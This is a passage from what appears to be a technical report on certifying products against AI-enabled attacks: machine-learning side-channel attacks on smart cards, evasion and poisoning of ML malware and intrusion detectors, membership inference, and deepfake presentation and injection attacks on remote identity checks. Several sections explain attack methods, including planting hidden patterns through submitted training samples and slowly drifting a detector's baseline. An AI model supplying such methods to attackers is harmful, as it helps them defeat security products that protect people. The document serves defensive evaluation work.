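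It is unclear whether the machine learning guide is formally part of AIS 46. One BSI page lists it there, but in November 2025 the table in BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)* listed the RSA and elliptic-curve guides under AIS 46 and left this one out. A laboratory should therefore ask the certification body whether the guide is mandatory for its evaluation.

### What the EUCC document requires

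The EUCC document on smart cards, which also contains the scoring method for attacks, includes attacks that use machine learning in its catalogue. Machine learning does not appear in the 2025 draft's list of changes, so the version the European Commission adopted in January 2024 probably covers these attacks too.

Evaluators must consider every attack in the catalogue, then agree with the certification body on which ones to carry out. ENISA considers machine learning especially suited to attacking public-key methods such as RSA. A neural network can learn to recognise the separate arithmetic steps of an RSA calculation, and their order can reveal the key from a single trace. ENISA also warns that partial success can be dangerous. If a network recovers 12 of the 16 bytes of an AES key, only about 4.3 billion (2<sup>32</sup>) possibilities remain, and an ordinary computer can try them all.

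To train the model, the evaluator needs a sample whose key is known or can be set to any value. If only a special laboratory sample allows this, the evaluator must ask the developer for one, explain the planned attack and estimate its difficulty both with and without the sample. The laboratory can then measure how much the chip leaks with its extra protections switched off and estimate how many traces an attack on the real product would take.

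A product may still pass after a network recovers its key in the laboratory if the attack would be impractical without the special sample, outsiders cannot freely obtain one, and the developer formally states that the function it relies on is not accessible in products already sold. The exception makes sense because an attacker who cannot train the model cannot use it. To guard against abuse, ENISA requires the developer to consider "sibling products", which are similar chips with fewer protections or more functions, because an attacker might train on one of those and then attack the certified chip.

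The evaluation report must justify the score for each factor, and the developer can challenge it before certification. When an evaluator estimates that an attack would take more than four months, ENISA rules out intuition and "success by chance" as grounds for the estimate.

These rules depend on the evaluator finding the best attack in the time available. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and that time has to cover physical tampering, induced faults and software attacks as well as side channels.

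### When the network fails

A laboratory can check whether a network has recovered the key by decrypting something with it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the chip may be secure, or the network may have been too small, badly trained or given the wrong part of the trace. Kim and colleagues warn that evaluators often cannot tell why a network failed. According to Rezaeezade, small changes in a network's settings or random starting values can completely change the outcome, and settings that work on one chip often fail on a similar one.

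An attack can succeed even when its average result is poor. Suppose an evaluator trains ten networks, and the correct key byte ranks first with one of them and 100th with the other nine. The average rank is about 90, but an attacker needs only one network that works and can recognise it by testing the key. The evaluator should therefore report the best result and the spread as well as the average.

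A chip can contain a decoy that makes a network fail. In *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation*, Bertrand, Bronchain and colleagues put two encryption circuits on one chip. One used masking and the real key *k*. The other had no protection and used a decoy key, *k* ⊕ δ, where δ was fixed on each device but different between devices. The decoy leaked much more, so a network trained on one device learned to read the decoy instead of the real key. On another device, with a different δ, it gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

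They simulated the attack with 2,000 training traces for each of the 256 values of *y*, or 512,000 in total:

| Devices used for training | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| One, with a different δ from the target's | The network settled on a wrong key |
| Ten, none with the target's δ | The correct key byte had an average rank of about 70 |
| 256, covering every possible δ | The network recovered the key |
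| Ten, including one with the target's δ | The network recovered the key with fewer traces |

A simpler statistical attack on the spread in the masked circuit's power use recovered the key after training on only one device. It worked because the evaluator knew that the real key was in a masked circuit. Bertrand and colleagues confirmed the effect by measuring a real programmable chip, though they admit that such a design is less realistic than ordinary countermeasures. A vendor would have to build the decoy deliberately, and an evaluator who reads the design should notice a second encryption circuit.

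Evaluators should test the network before treating its failure as evidence that a chip is secure. They can first run it on a sample with the protections switched off. If it can't recover the key there, its failure on the finished product is very weak evidence. If it can, they should switch the protections back on one at a time and also try a classical attack chosen with knowledge of the design. These tests can't prove that no better network exists, but they rule out the most obvious mistakes.

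### Should laboratories assume the strongest attacker?

Rezaeezade describes one response to this uncertainty, a strategy called "working backwards". The laboratory first attacks with the greatest capabilities it can assume, then removes them one by one. For example, it might know every random mask while training the model and recover the key with 50 traces. If the same attack takes 50,000 traces when the masks are unknown, the product's security depends heavily on keeping the masks secret.

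The main argument for this approach is that evaluators who start with a weak attack can mistake their own lack of skill for the chip's strength. Attackers also improve after certification. ENISA assumes that a generation of cards stays in use for three to five years, which is long enough for a difficult technique to become available as free software.

The argument against it is that a product could fail because of an attack that nobody outside the laboratory could carry out. Extra access and analysis also cost money, which the developer usually pays. *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* proposes looking for the weakest attacker who can succeed, for example the one who needs the fewest training measurements. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know, since an attack that needs 500 measurements is more worrying than one that needs 500,000.

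An evaluator can combine the two approaches by using the strongest attacker to find a weakness and the weakest successful attacker to rate it. The smart card method already allows for this because evaluators calculate the score with and without special samples. This is much harder in a pass/fail scheme.

### The contrast with FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption inside a product. Rezaeezade describes FIPS 140's approach to side channels as cheaper than that of the Common Criteria, because the laboratory runs a standard test and does not have to recover a key. The latest version, FIPS 140-3, introduces a method called Test Vector Leakage Assessment.

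The tester records one set of traces while the module repeatedly processes the same input, and another while it processes random inputs. If the two sets differ clearly, the module's power use depends on its data. The usual comparison, made at each moment in the trace, is

*t* = (mean<sub>1</sub> − mean<sub>2</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>1</sub>²/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>²/*n*<sub>2</sub>)

where *s*² is the variance of each set and *n* is its number of traces. Testers commonly treat a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak.

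The test is quick and repeatable, and it does not depend on anyone's skill at training networks. However, it does not show whether an attacker could use a leak it finds or how much effort that would take. It can also miss leaks. In the masked-bit example, the averages are identical, so this version of the test would find nothing, although an attacker could use the difference in spread.

The result also depends on how many traces the tester collects, because *t* grows with the square root of that number. A module that scores 2 with 10,000 traces should reach 4.5 with about 51,000. A pass therefore shows only that the tester found no clear difference with that many traces, not that an attack using a neural network would fail. Adding a network to the test would bring back the problem of judging whether it was well trained.

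### What other products can borrow

Chip evaluators accounted for attackers who use AI by changing the list of attacks to consider and the rules for rating them. They did not add a new functional requirement. A technical community could likewise add AI-assisted code analysis to the firewall evaluator's list of methods.

Evaluators could also use the check on failed attacks for other products. For example, if a language model finds no flaws in a firewall's code, they could plant several realistic errors in a copy and see how many the model finds before relying on its result. If it misses most of them, its failure to find flaws in the real product is weak evidence that there are none.

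Progress would be harder to measure for a model that searches code for exploits than for an attack on a chip. With a chip, the evaluator can see the correct key rise in the ranking as traces accumulate and estimate when the attack will succeed. The failed attack on ASCAD gave this kind of warning. A search of code usually produces either a working exploit or nothing, so the evaluator can learn little from 20 failed attempts about the next 200.

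The exception for attackers who have nothing to train on does not apply to the firewall either. A smart card developer can withhold the special samples that outsiders would need for training, but an attacker with a general language model does not need to train it on the firewall, because the model's developer has already done the expensive training.

Chip evaluation also had more time to adapt. The first deep learning attacks came in 2016 and BSI's guide in 2024, and throughout those eight years attackers still needed a device to measure and suitable equipment. AI's hacking abilities are improving too quickly for an eight-year process, as AISI's estimates show, so guidance that names particular models would be out of date long before a technical community agreed on it. It would be more practical to set a fixed procedure for testing and rating AI tools and let the certification body update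 the list of tools separately.

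## What should be required of products that rely on a predictive model?

Many security products use a predictive model to separate harmful from harmless activity. A malware detector scores how likely each file is to be malicious and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A network intrusion detector does much the same with connections.

Lowering a detector's threshold for flagging files catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Suppose a company scans 100,000 new files a day, and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 96 percent of malware and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate files will raise 96 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A developer can always make a detector harder to fool by having it block more files, including legitimate ones, so a requirement to resist attacks is of little use unless it also limits false alarms.

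### A definition of robustness to evasion

Let *f*(*x*) be the detector's decision on an input *x*, and let *A*(*x*) be the allowed set, meaning all the altered versions of *x* that the attacker may try. The detector is robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

Even a thousand failed attempts to get an altered file past a detector do not prove that it is robust, since a single success would show that it is not. Robustness also does not depend on whether the original decision was right. A detector that blocks every file is perfectly robust, and so is one that misses every version of a virus. A requirement therefore also has to set a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

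Most research on evasion has used images, where the attacker may usually change every pixel, but only by a small amount. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives the standard limit for one common benchmark as 8/255 of the brightness range. Such a limit works for images because small changes to the pixels don't change what the picture shows.

For programs, a limit on the size of the change allows some edits that break the program and excludes others that leave its behaviour unchanged. On ordinary PC processors, the byte 74 (in hexadecimal) can mean "jump if equal" and 75 "jump if not equal", so the smallest possible change can reverse a program's logic and break it. Yet an attacker can append a megabyte of unused data without affecting how the program runs. The requirement should therefore be that the altered file behaves the same as the original. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection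 Models* (2026) writes this condition as Sem(*x*′) = Sem(*x*), where *x* is the original file, *x*′ is the altered one, and Sem stands for the program's behaviour.

That condition is too broad to test directly, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. An author can instead list the kinds of change that count, set a size limit for each, and have the evaluator run the altered malware to confirm that it still works.

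An attacker who alters network traffic can delay packets, pad them or split their contents, but cannot choose the server's replies, and the exploit still has to reach its target. Detectors often use summary figures that depend on one another. For example, a connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. If an attack raises the average to 900 without changing the other two figures, the resulting connection cannot exist. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two research groups found that methods developed for images produce impossible examples like this in security data. A laboratory that used these methods could fail a detector for missing attacks that cannot be carried out.

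### Thirty malware detectors under attack

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models that classify Windows programs without running them. The researchers trained all the models on the same collection of about 750,000 files, setting aside a fifth for validation and testing, and then attacked them with altered versions of 5,000 programs. Each attack could query a model up to 500 times. The attacks rewrote an obsolete header, inserted up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, or added unused sections, potentially megabytes in total, copied from legitimate programs.

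The robustness score below is the share of altered files that the model still detected, averaged over increasing numbers of changed bytes. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. The times are calculated from the benchmark's speed scores.

| Model | F1, ordinary test | Robustness | F1, files from 2019–2022 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
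| BBDNN, a neural network that reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| BBDNN with random deletions | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| BBDNN voting on fixed chunks | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

MalConv and the decision trees were equally accurate on the ordinary test, so a laboratory that measured only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. Under attack, one was more than four times as robust as the other. Even the weakest attacks in the benchmark defeated ResNet18.

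BBDNN's high score calls for more caution because much of the added content may have landed beyond the first 100 KB, which is all the model reads. An attacker who knew this could try to put the malicious part beyond that point instead. The benchmark's attacks did not do this, so evaluators have good reason to design at least one attack around the particular product.

Researchers have also evaded commercial detectors. Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrations against Cylance's malware detector, Proofpoint's email protection and a detector of traffic between malware and its operators. The Cylance attack was universal, meaning one method worked on many files. It may take an expert to find such an attack, but someone with very little skill may then be able to repeat it.

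### Ways to harden the model

Adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data, mainly protects against the kinds of alteration the developer thought to include. It is also slow. Ponte and colleagues left it out of EXE-Bench because the fastest published method took 5.7 days to go through fewer than 300,000 files three times, and the slowest took months. Their decision trees trained in four minutes once the features were ready. A developer who releases a new model every week would struggle to fit adversarial training in.

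Certified methods prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision. One method splits a file into chunks, judges each separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose a malicious file fills ten 32 KB chunks, and the model judges eight malicious and two harmless. Appending five harmless chunks still leaves a malicious majority of eight to seven, so no attacker can reverse the decision by appending 160 KB or less. With seven extra chunks, the harmless votes win nine to eight. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can add megabytes.

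This helps explain why certified versions of BBDNN did worse in the benchmark than the plain model, even though the comparison favoured them. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing, so the researchers reused files designed to fool other models.

Random deletion is a form of randomised smoothing that removes different bytes from each copy of a file instead of adding noise. The benchmark used 100 copies per file, but estimating the actual guarantee would take about 4,000 copies. At the same speed, that is roughly two minutes per file. The effect on accuracy depends on the method. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) reports that randomised smoothing significantly lowered a Windows detector's accuracy. In EXE-Bench, random deletion left BBDNN's F1 almost unchanged, while blanking out random bytes cut it from 0.97 to 0.67.

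Input checks can require fewer resources and, for some changes, be just as certain. If the product blanks every header field that Windows ignores, and does so before the model sees the file, rewriting those fields cannot affect the decision. The product could also discard data appended to the end of a program, but some installers legitimately keep their contents there, so this could cause false alarms or hide malware from the model. Checks that try to recognise adversarial files in general are much less promising. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that detecting such files is as hard as building a model that resists them.

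A developer can also choose a monotone model, whose suspicion score cannot fall when someone adds content to a file. *More Is Never Less* (2026) proposes such models as a defence that requires few resources against attacks that only add material. However, harmless content can then no longer offset a suspicious component, so a legitimate program that contains one may cause a false alarm. Monotonicity also does not protect against an attacker who replaces or encrypts the malicious part.

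### Should the laboratory test the model or the whole product?

Vendors can object that all this concerns only the model, which no customer uses alone. A commercial product may check a file against known signatures, pass it to a model and then run it in an isolated environment to watch what it does. The other checks may catch an altered file that evades the model, so the laboratory should test the whole product.

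Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in a second study, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. They built a detector called OBELISK with three layers: 236 public signatures, a decision-tree model, and a neural network that processes emulator reports. They tested 37 configurations against altered versions of 700 malware samples, 100 from each of seven families, and varied what the attacker knew.

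The results support part of the objection. In the standard configuration, the signatures alone stopped about 75 percent of the altered files when the attacker did not know them. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided triggering them, they stopped about 25 percent. Vendors often store signatures on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract them, so an evaluator should not assume the signatures will stay secret.

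The layers also affected one another. To save time, some configurations let the model decide clear cases and sent only uncertain files to the emulator. The most aggressive configuration still caught about 96 percent of unaltered malware with about 1 percent false alarms. But an attacker only had to push the model's score below 3.7 percent to skip the emulator. The final layer was also trained on only 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it. The standard configuration was the most robust overall, but it took more than four seconds per file on average because legitimate files went through every layer. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware* (2025) notes that earlier studies had not considered how each layer influences the next.

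Ponte and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone can underestimate the product's security, because earlier layers may stop an attack. They also conclude that it can overestimate security, because attackers can concentrate on files that get past every layer. Their figures probably overestimate security too, because they did not attack the emulator layer and did not use the whole product's outputs to improve their attacks on the first layers.

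The vendor is therefore right that the verdict should be based on the whole product. The laboratory should still repeat the test without any layer that an attacker could learn about or disable, such as cloud analysis, which is unavailable when a laptop is offline. Otherwise a product could pass because of a signature list an attacker can read or a connection an attacker can cut.

Layers also create an availability problem. The emulator took about 8.1 seconds per file, so one emulator processing one file at a time can handle around 10,700 files a day. An attacker who submits more than that, all altered to get past the first two layers, can create a backlog. The Security Target should state whether the product then holds new files, which delays legitimate work, or lets them through.

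### A requirement and test for evasion

The requirements in this section are illustrations and do not come from a published profile. Their percentages are placeholders that an author would adjust to the product. For a Windows malware detector, a requirement could read:

> When an attacker alters malware samples that the product blocks, the product shall still block at least 90 percent of them. This requirement covers rewriting header fields that Windows ignores, inserting up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, adding up to 50 unused sections copied from legitimate programs, appending up to 1 MB, and any combination of these changes. The product shall block at most 0.1 percent of legitimate files at the same settings.

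The evaluator would start with recent malware from several families, alter each sample and run it to confirm that it still does harm. With a budget of, say, 500 queries per sample, the evaluator would try several attacks, including at least one designed for this product. The evaluator would then measure false alarms on recent legitimate software without changing any settings. If the vendor raised the threshold to meet the false-alarm limit, the evaluator would have to repeat the whole evasion test.

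A query limit may be realistic for a detector that runs on the vendor's server. If attackers can buy the detector and run it themselves, they can query it almost without limit and may be able to extract the model, so the evaluator should have the model and the signatures from the start.

A sample should count as evading detection if any of the attacks worked on it. If three attacks each succeed on 10 percent of samples, their average success rate is 10 percent, but together they could succeed on up to 30 percent. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in leading image models. The gap may differ for malware, but a real attacker would use whichever method works.

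For a network intrusion detector, the requirement could instead allow the attacker to delay packets by up to a minute, pad them, split them or mix the attack with ordinary connections. The evaluator would send the altered attack through the detector to a vulnerable server and count an undetected attack as a miss only if it succeeded against the server. With the detector at the same settings, the evaluator would also replay several weeks of legitimate traffic, including unusual but harmless events such as backups and software updates, to measure false alarms.

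### Poisoning through updates and customer data

A detector's accuracy also declines without any attack, because software and malware change. The F1 score of the decision trees in EXE-Bench fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on files dated roughly one to four years after the newest training data. Developers respond by retraining on new samples, but many of these come from customers or malware-sharing services, so attackers can get their own samples into the training data.

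The attacker only needs to get samples into the model's training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which Severi and colleagues chose a small pattern using explainability techniques, which show which features most influence a model's output. An attacker can put such a pattern into harmless files and submit them. Antivirus tools correctly label the files harmless, so the model learns to associate the pattern with harmless files, and the attacker then adds it to malware. Severi and colleagues attacked four types of model using Windows, PDF and Android files, and two established methods for filtering out poisoned data did not work.

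A digital signature on an update shows that the vendor released the model and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it does not rule out that the vendor trained the model on poisoned data.

A detector that learns on the customer's own network can drift without anyone submitting a file. Suppose an intrusion detector starts with a baseline of 1 GB of outgoing data a day and raises an alarm at anything over 1.5 times the baseline. Each night it sets the new baseline to 90 percent of the old one plus 10 percent of that day's traffic. An attacker who keeps traffic exactly at the limit raises the baseline by 5 percent a day, and after 39 days can send 10 GB in a day without an alarm. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant.

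The available defences all have costs:

- The developer can filter out suspicious samples before training, but the filter may also discard unusual legitimate software.
- Limiting how much each source contributes makes the attacker control more sources. One intrusion detector that Vassilev and colleagues cite assumes that less than 2 percent of its training data is malicious. If each customer could supply at most 0.1 percent, 20 colluding accounts would reach that level.
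- Training separate models on separate parts of the data can give a guarantee. If 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a file is malicious, and each poisoned sample can affect only one model, nine poisoned samples cannot reverse the decision. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and a real attacker may submit thousands of samples.
- Keeping records of where each sample came from does not stop the attack, but it lets the developer trace and remove the poisoned samples later.

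A requirement for a product that retrains its own model could combine several of these:

The product shall test each retrained model on a protected reference set before using it. It shall reject the model if the detection rate for any malware family in the set falls by more than 2 percentage points, or if the false alarm rate exceeds 0.1 percent. It shall take at most 0.1 percent of its training samples from any one source. It shall also let an administrator restore the previous model.

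Checking detection for each malware family matters because the overall detection rate can hide a targeted attack. If one ransomware family makes up 0.5 percent of the reference malware, missing every sample of it lowers the overall rate by only half a percentage point.

To test the requirement, the evaluator would submit poisoned samples through the same channel as an ordinary customer, using several accounts and submitting up to the permitted limit. In one run, the evaluator would try to make the product miss a chosen malware family. In another, the evaluator would try to plant a hidden pattern in the model. After retraining, the evaluator would add that pattern to malware the product previously caught. The reference set will probably not reveal the second attack because none of its files contain the pattern, so the product has to rely on its other limits. If the vendor retrains the model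 at its own site, the laboratory needs access to a copy of that process to run the same test.

For the intrusion detector in the example, the product could cap expected traffic at twice the amount an administrator last approved. The evaluator would simulate the 39-day attack on an accelerated clock and check that expected traffic stops rising at 2 GB. The cap would cause more false alarms when a business really does grow, until someone approves the new level.

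Attackers can also use poisoning to cause false alarms. In an early experiment on spam filters, researchers put long lists of words from legitimate emails into spam, which taught the filter to block legitimate emails. Owners may turn off a security product that keeps blocking normal work, so the poisoning test should measure both false alarms and missed attacks after retraining.

### What a detector can reveal about its training data

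A vendor may train its detector on customers' files or traffic. In a membership inference attack, someone uses the detector's outputs to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the record is an unreleased program, the attack could reveal that a company has a copy.

The simplest membership inference attack works because models tend to be more confident about data they have seen. If the model gives the correct label a probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, and the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would guess that a record with a probability of 0.99 (a loss of 0.01) was in the training data and that one with a probability of 0.80 (a loss of 0.22) was not. The attacker needs a copy of the record, its correct label and access to the model's confidence scores. In stronger versions,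 the attacker trains substitute models to learn how confidence differs between records inside and outside the training data.

A requirement could read:

> The product shall show ordinary users its verdict without a confidence score. A person with a user account shall not be able to identify more than 3 percent of the training records while wrongly identifying at most 1 percent of other records as training records.

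The evaluator would give the vendor 2,000 new records, have the vendor train on a random half of them, then query the product and guess which records were used. A good average score for the product is not enough, because an attack that is usually wrong may still identify a few records with near certainty. The requirement therefore fixes the share of wrong identifications at a low level.

If a vendor claims differential privacy, an evaluator can test the claim by trying to identify which records were used in training. Under the original definition, with privacy parameter ε, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1 percent of outside records as training records can correctly identify at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> percent of training records. For ε = 1, that limit is 2.7 percent, so the vendor's claim would be false if the evaluator reliably identified 5 percent at the same error rate.

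Protecting privacy can also increase false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that some learning tasks require memorisation for high accuracy, and differential privacy restricts memorisation. A program that only one company uses may appear once in the training data, so a more private detector could be more likely to flag it. Hiding confidence scores makes it harder for staff to sort real alarms from false ones, although the product could still show the scores to administrators. Vendors that use either measure should still take the simplest precaution and avoid training on customer data that the detector does not need.

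### How NIST's draft overlay treats the same threats

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for organisations and their computer systems. An overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to a particular use. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, as part of a project then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. The outline contains eleven worked examples and links each to attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

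| Threat | Examples of what NIST expects from the organisation |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Set quality metrics, including resilience to known attacks, and do not deploy a model that falls short. Check how configuration changes affect the model's behaviour |
| Poisoning | Give each training pipeline its own identity and access to only the data it needs. Record the approved configuration of models, data pipelines and libraries |
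| Privacy attacks and model extraction | Prevent information about the model and its training data from leaking, and test for leaks. Monitor queries for unusual activity |

These measures would be most useful for protecting the environment where a vendor trains its detector. They are less suitable as functional requirements for the detector, because each vendor sets its own metrics and thresholds. Two vendors could follow the same control even if one accepts a detector that misses 5 percent of altered malware and the other accepts one that misses half.

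The outline is also incomplete, as NIST acknowledges. None of the worked examples cites the taxonomy's entries for backdoor poisoning or for attacks that waste a model's computing time. The example on denial of service cites model extraction instead. NIST lists many more controls that it might include, such as input validation, penetration testing, records of where components came from, and differential privacy. The outline's two use cases are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so it does not address a detector whose inputs come from people trying to fool it.

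NIST planned to release a full draft for comment by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In October, the project's renamed web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest version for predictive AI. The new name follows an executive order that requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so anyone looking for the next draft will need to search for both terms.

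## What should be required against synthetic faces, voices and messages?

Attackers can use generative AI to make convincing faces, voices and emails, and use them against identity checks, biometric logins and message filters. AI is the attacker's tool here, but the targeted product usually also contains a predictive model, which the attacker can try to evade.

A bank that lets people open an account from home may ask applicants to film their passport and then their face in its app. The bank compares the two faces and checks that a live person is in front of the camera. An impostor with someone else's passport needs a video that resembles the victim and appears to be live.

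### Two routes for a fake face

In a presentation attack, the impostor shows the fake to the real camera, for example by wearing a mask or holding up a tablet that plays a deepfake. In a biometric data injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's data with a fake video before the product analyses it. An impostor can use a fake voice in the same two ways, by playing it into a real microphone or feeding it in through a virtual one.

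Injection appeals to attackers because it avoids holding a screen up to the camera. Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that the best liveness checks easily recognise such a screen, while an injected video loses little or no quality. Carta edits the European standard on injection and directs a laboratory that tests for it, so he has an interest in the subject, but his reasoning is easy to follow, since a product that looks for a tablet's edges and reflections will find none in a video file.

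An impostor can inject a video either by installing a fake camera, such as a program that the computer treats as a webcam, or by intercepting the real camera's images and replacing them before they reach the product. Fake cameras are easy to set up on a computer. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft, describes setting one up on a phone as harder but possible. It may take a phone with its built-in restrictions removed and someone who can reverse-engineer the app, though the impostor might also find a modified operating system online that already includes a virtual camera.

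Both kinds of fake camera have worked outside the literature on deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports that the security company CyberArk got past Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, with a circuit board that imitated a webcam. Criminals in China used a similar method against a government identity check to steal $70 million, and nobody noticed for two years.

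A test for one route gives no assurance about the other. A check for virtual cameras cannot stop a silicone mask, because the real camera films the mask. A mask detector may never have been trained or tested on injected deepfakes. The bank therefore needs both tests for both the passport and the face. A diagram by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, shows an attacker injecting a video of the document or the data from its chip, as well as a video of the face.

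### Measuring presentation attacks

ISO/IEC 30107-3, last revised in 2023, specifies how to test and report presentation attack detection. Its two main error rates are:

- **APCER**, the share of attack presentations that the product wrongly accepts as genuine,
- **BPCER**, the share of genuine presentations that the product wrongly rejects as attacks.

Laboratories calculate APCER separately for each type of fake. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 attempts with each of four types and records these results:

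| Type of fake | Accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 0 | 0% |
| Tablet screen | 2 | 2% |
| Paper mask | 4 | 4% |
| Silicone mask | 18 | 18% |

The average error rate is 6 percent, but an impostor who knows about the silicone masks will use one, so the relevant rate is the 18 percent for those masks. If the product also rejects 30 of 1,000 genuine presentations, its BPCER is 3 percent.

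Suppose 10,000 people a day try to open an account, and 20 of them wear silicone masks. The product lets about four impostors past the liveness check and turns away 299 genuine applicants. If a stricter setting cuts APCER to 5 percent but raises BPCER to 10 percent, the product lets only one impostor past but turns away 998 genuine applicants.

Retries raise an impostor's chance of success. If each attempt with a silicone mask has an independent 18 percent chance of success, an impostor who gets three attempts has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A requirement should therefore limit retries as well as APCER.

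Neither rate measures face matching. A product with an excellent false acceptance rate, meaning that it rarely confuses two people, may still match a good deepfake to the victim's passport, and the matching step helps less as deepfakes improve.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to measure these rates but doesn't set a level that products must reach. ISO/IEC 19989, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, connects the measurements to the Common Criteria. It adds functional requirements for biometrics to the standard catalogue and gives evaluators corresponding activities. Part 3 covers presentation attacks. Parts 1 and 3 are under revision, and the German standards body DIN dates the start of work on Part 3 to March 2026.

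### Testing for injection

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), from the European standards body CEN, was the first European standard on injection attacks. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years. ISO/IEC 25456, the international standard based on it, is still a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date, about when the European standard's initial term ends. iBeta, a testing company, already offers evaluations up to the highest of the European standard's three levels.

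The April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 25456 sets out the levels as follows.

| Level | Types of fake | Injection methods | Time | Hardest attacks the product must detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or 2–3 days at a laboratory | Basic |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Moderate |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | High |

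At the upper two levels, the evaluator must include fakes and methods that the Security Target does not list. This rule is useful because a developer can easily tune a product to a published list.

If an attack works once and the evaluator can reproduce it, the product has a vulnerability, regardless of the attack's success rate. The evaluator then rates the attack's difficulty. This makes sense for injection, because an attacker who finds a working method can repeat it at will. The evaluator still measures BPCER, and ISO/IEC gives 15 percent as an example of a rate too high to pass. At that rate, the bank would reject 1,500 of every 10,000 genuine applicants.

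ISO/IEC rates difficulty by adapting the smart card method. It renames the identification phase "discovery" and adds factors for how hard it is to get the victim's biometric data and how closely anyone watches the attempt. A total of 30 to 39 points is Moderate, and 40 or more is High.

Suppose an attacker builds a fake hardware camera and animates the victim's face by hand. Nobody supervises the attempt, so supervision adds no points, and photos of the victim are easy to find.

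| Factor | By hand: discovery + exploitation | With a deepfake tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 + 6 | 6 + 6 |
| Expertise | 7 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Equipment | 4 + 6 | 4 + 6 |
| Access to the product | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Victim's biometric data | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **37** |

The tool replaces the animator, so the attack no longer needs experts in two unrelated fields, and preparation takes less than 25 working days. The attack would not count against a product at the Substantial level if it scored 43 points, but it would at 37.

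Under one rule in the draft, an evaluator who cannot get any injection method to work in the time allowed does not have to make the fakes. The product can then pass because it blocked every virtual camera the laboratory tried, without anyone learning whether it recognises a deepfake. When someone later finds a camera that it does not block, its deepfake detection will be untested. Chip laboratories deal with a similar problem by switching protections off, and evaluation requirements could include the same step. The developer would supply a version of the product without the camera checks, and the laboratory would inject its fakes into that version.

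### Rules for identity checks

The bank's customers may want a digital identity that other organisations accept, and the rules for this go further than a test method. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, sets requirements for identity proofing in TS 119 461, mainly for trust services such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures.

A remote identity check must capture video of the applicant's face during the check, confirm that a live person is present, look for generated or manipulated faces, and prevent attackers from injecting false video into the system. Accredited laboratories must test the defences against both presentation attacks, where a fake is shown to the camera, and injection attacks before the end of 2026, and again at least every two years. They use ISO/IEC 19989-3 for presentation attacks and CEN/TS 18099 for injection attacks, at the Substantial level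 for "Baseline" identity proofing and the High level for "Extended".

ETSI sets no maximum APCER (the share of attacks accepted as genuine) because it expects technology to improve quickly. Instead, each provider must state its own goal, at least as strict as industry best practice, and meet it. Providers must also state a goal for BPCER (the share of genuine users rejected as attacks), but only "should" meet it. Letting providers set the goals keeps the rule from going out of date, but a buyer cannot tell from a statement of conformity whether a service accepts 1 percent of silicone masks or 10 percent. Providers could solve this by publishing their goal and result for each type of fake.

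The product must also check at least three of a physical document's security features, including two that change appearance as the applicant tilts the document. It should vary which features it checks so that a forger cannot prepare for particular ones.

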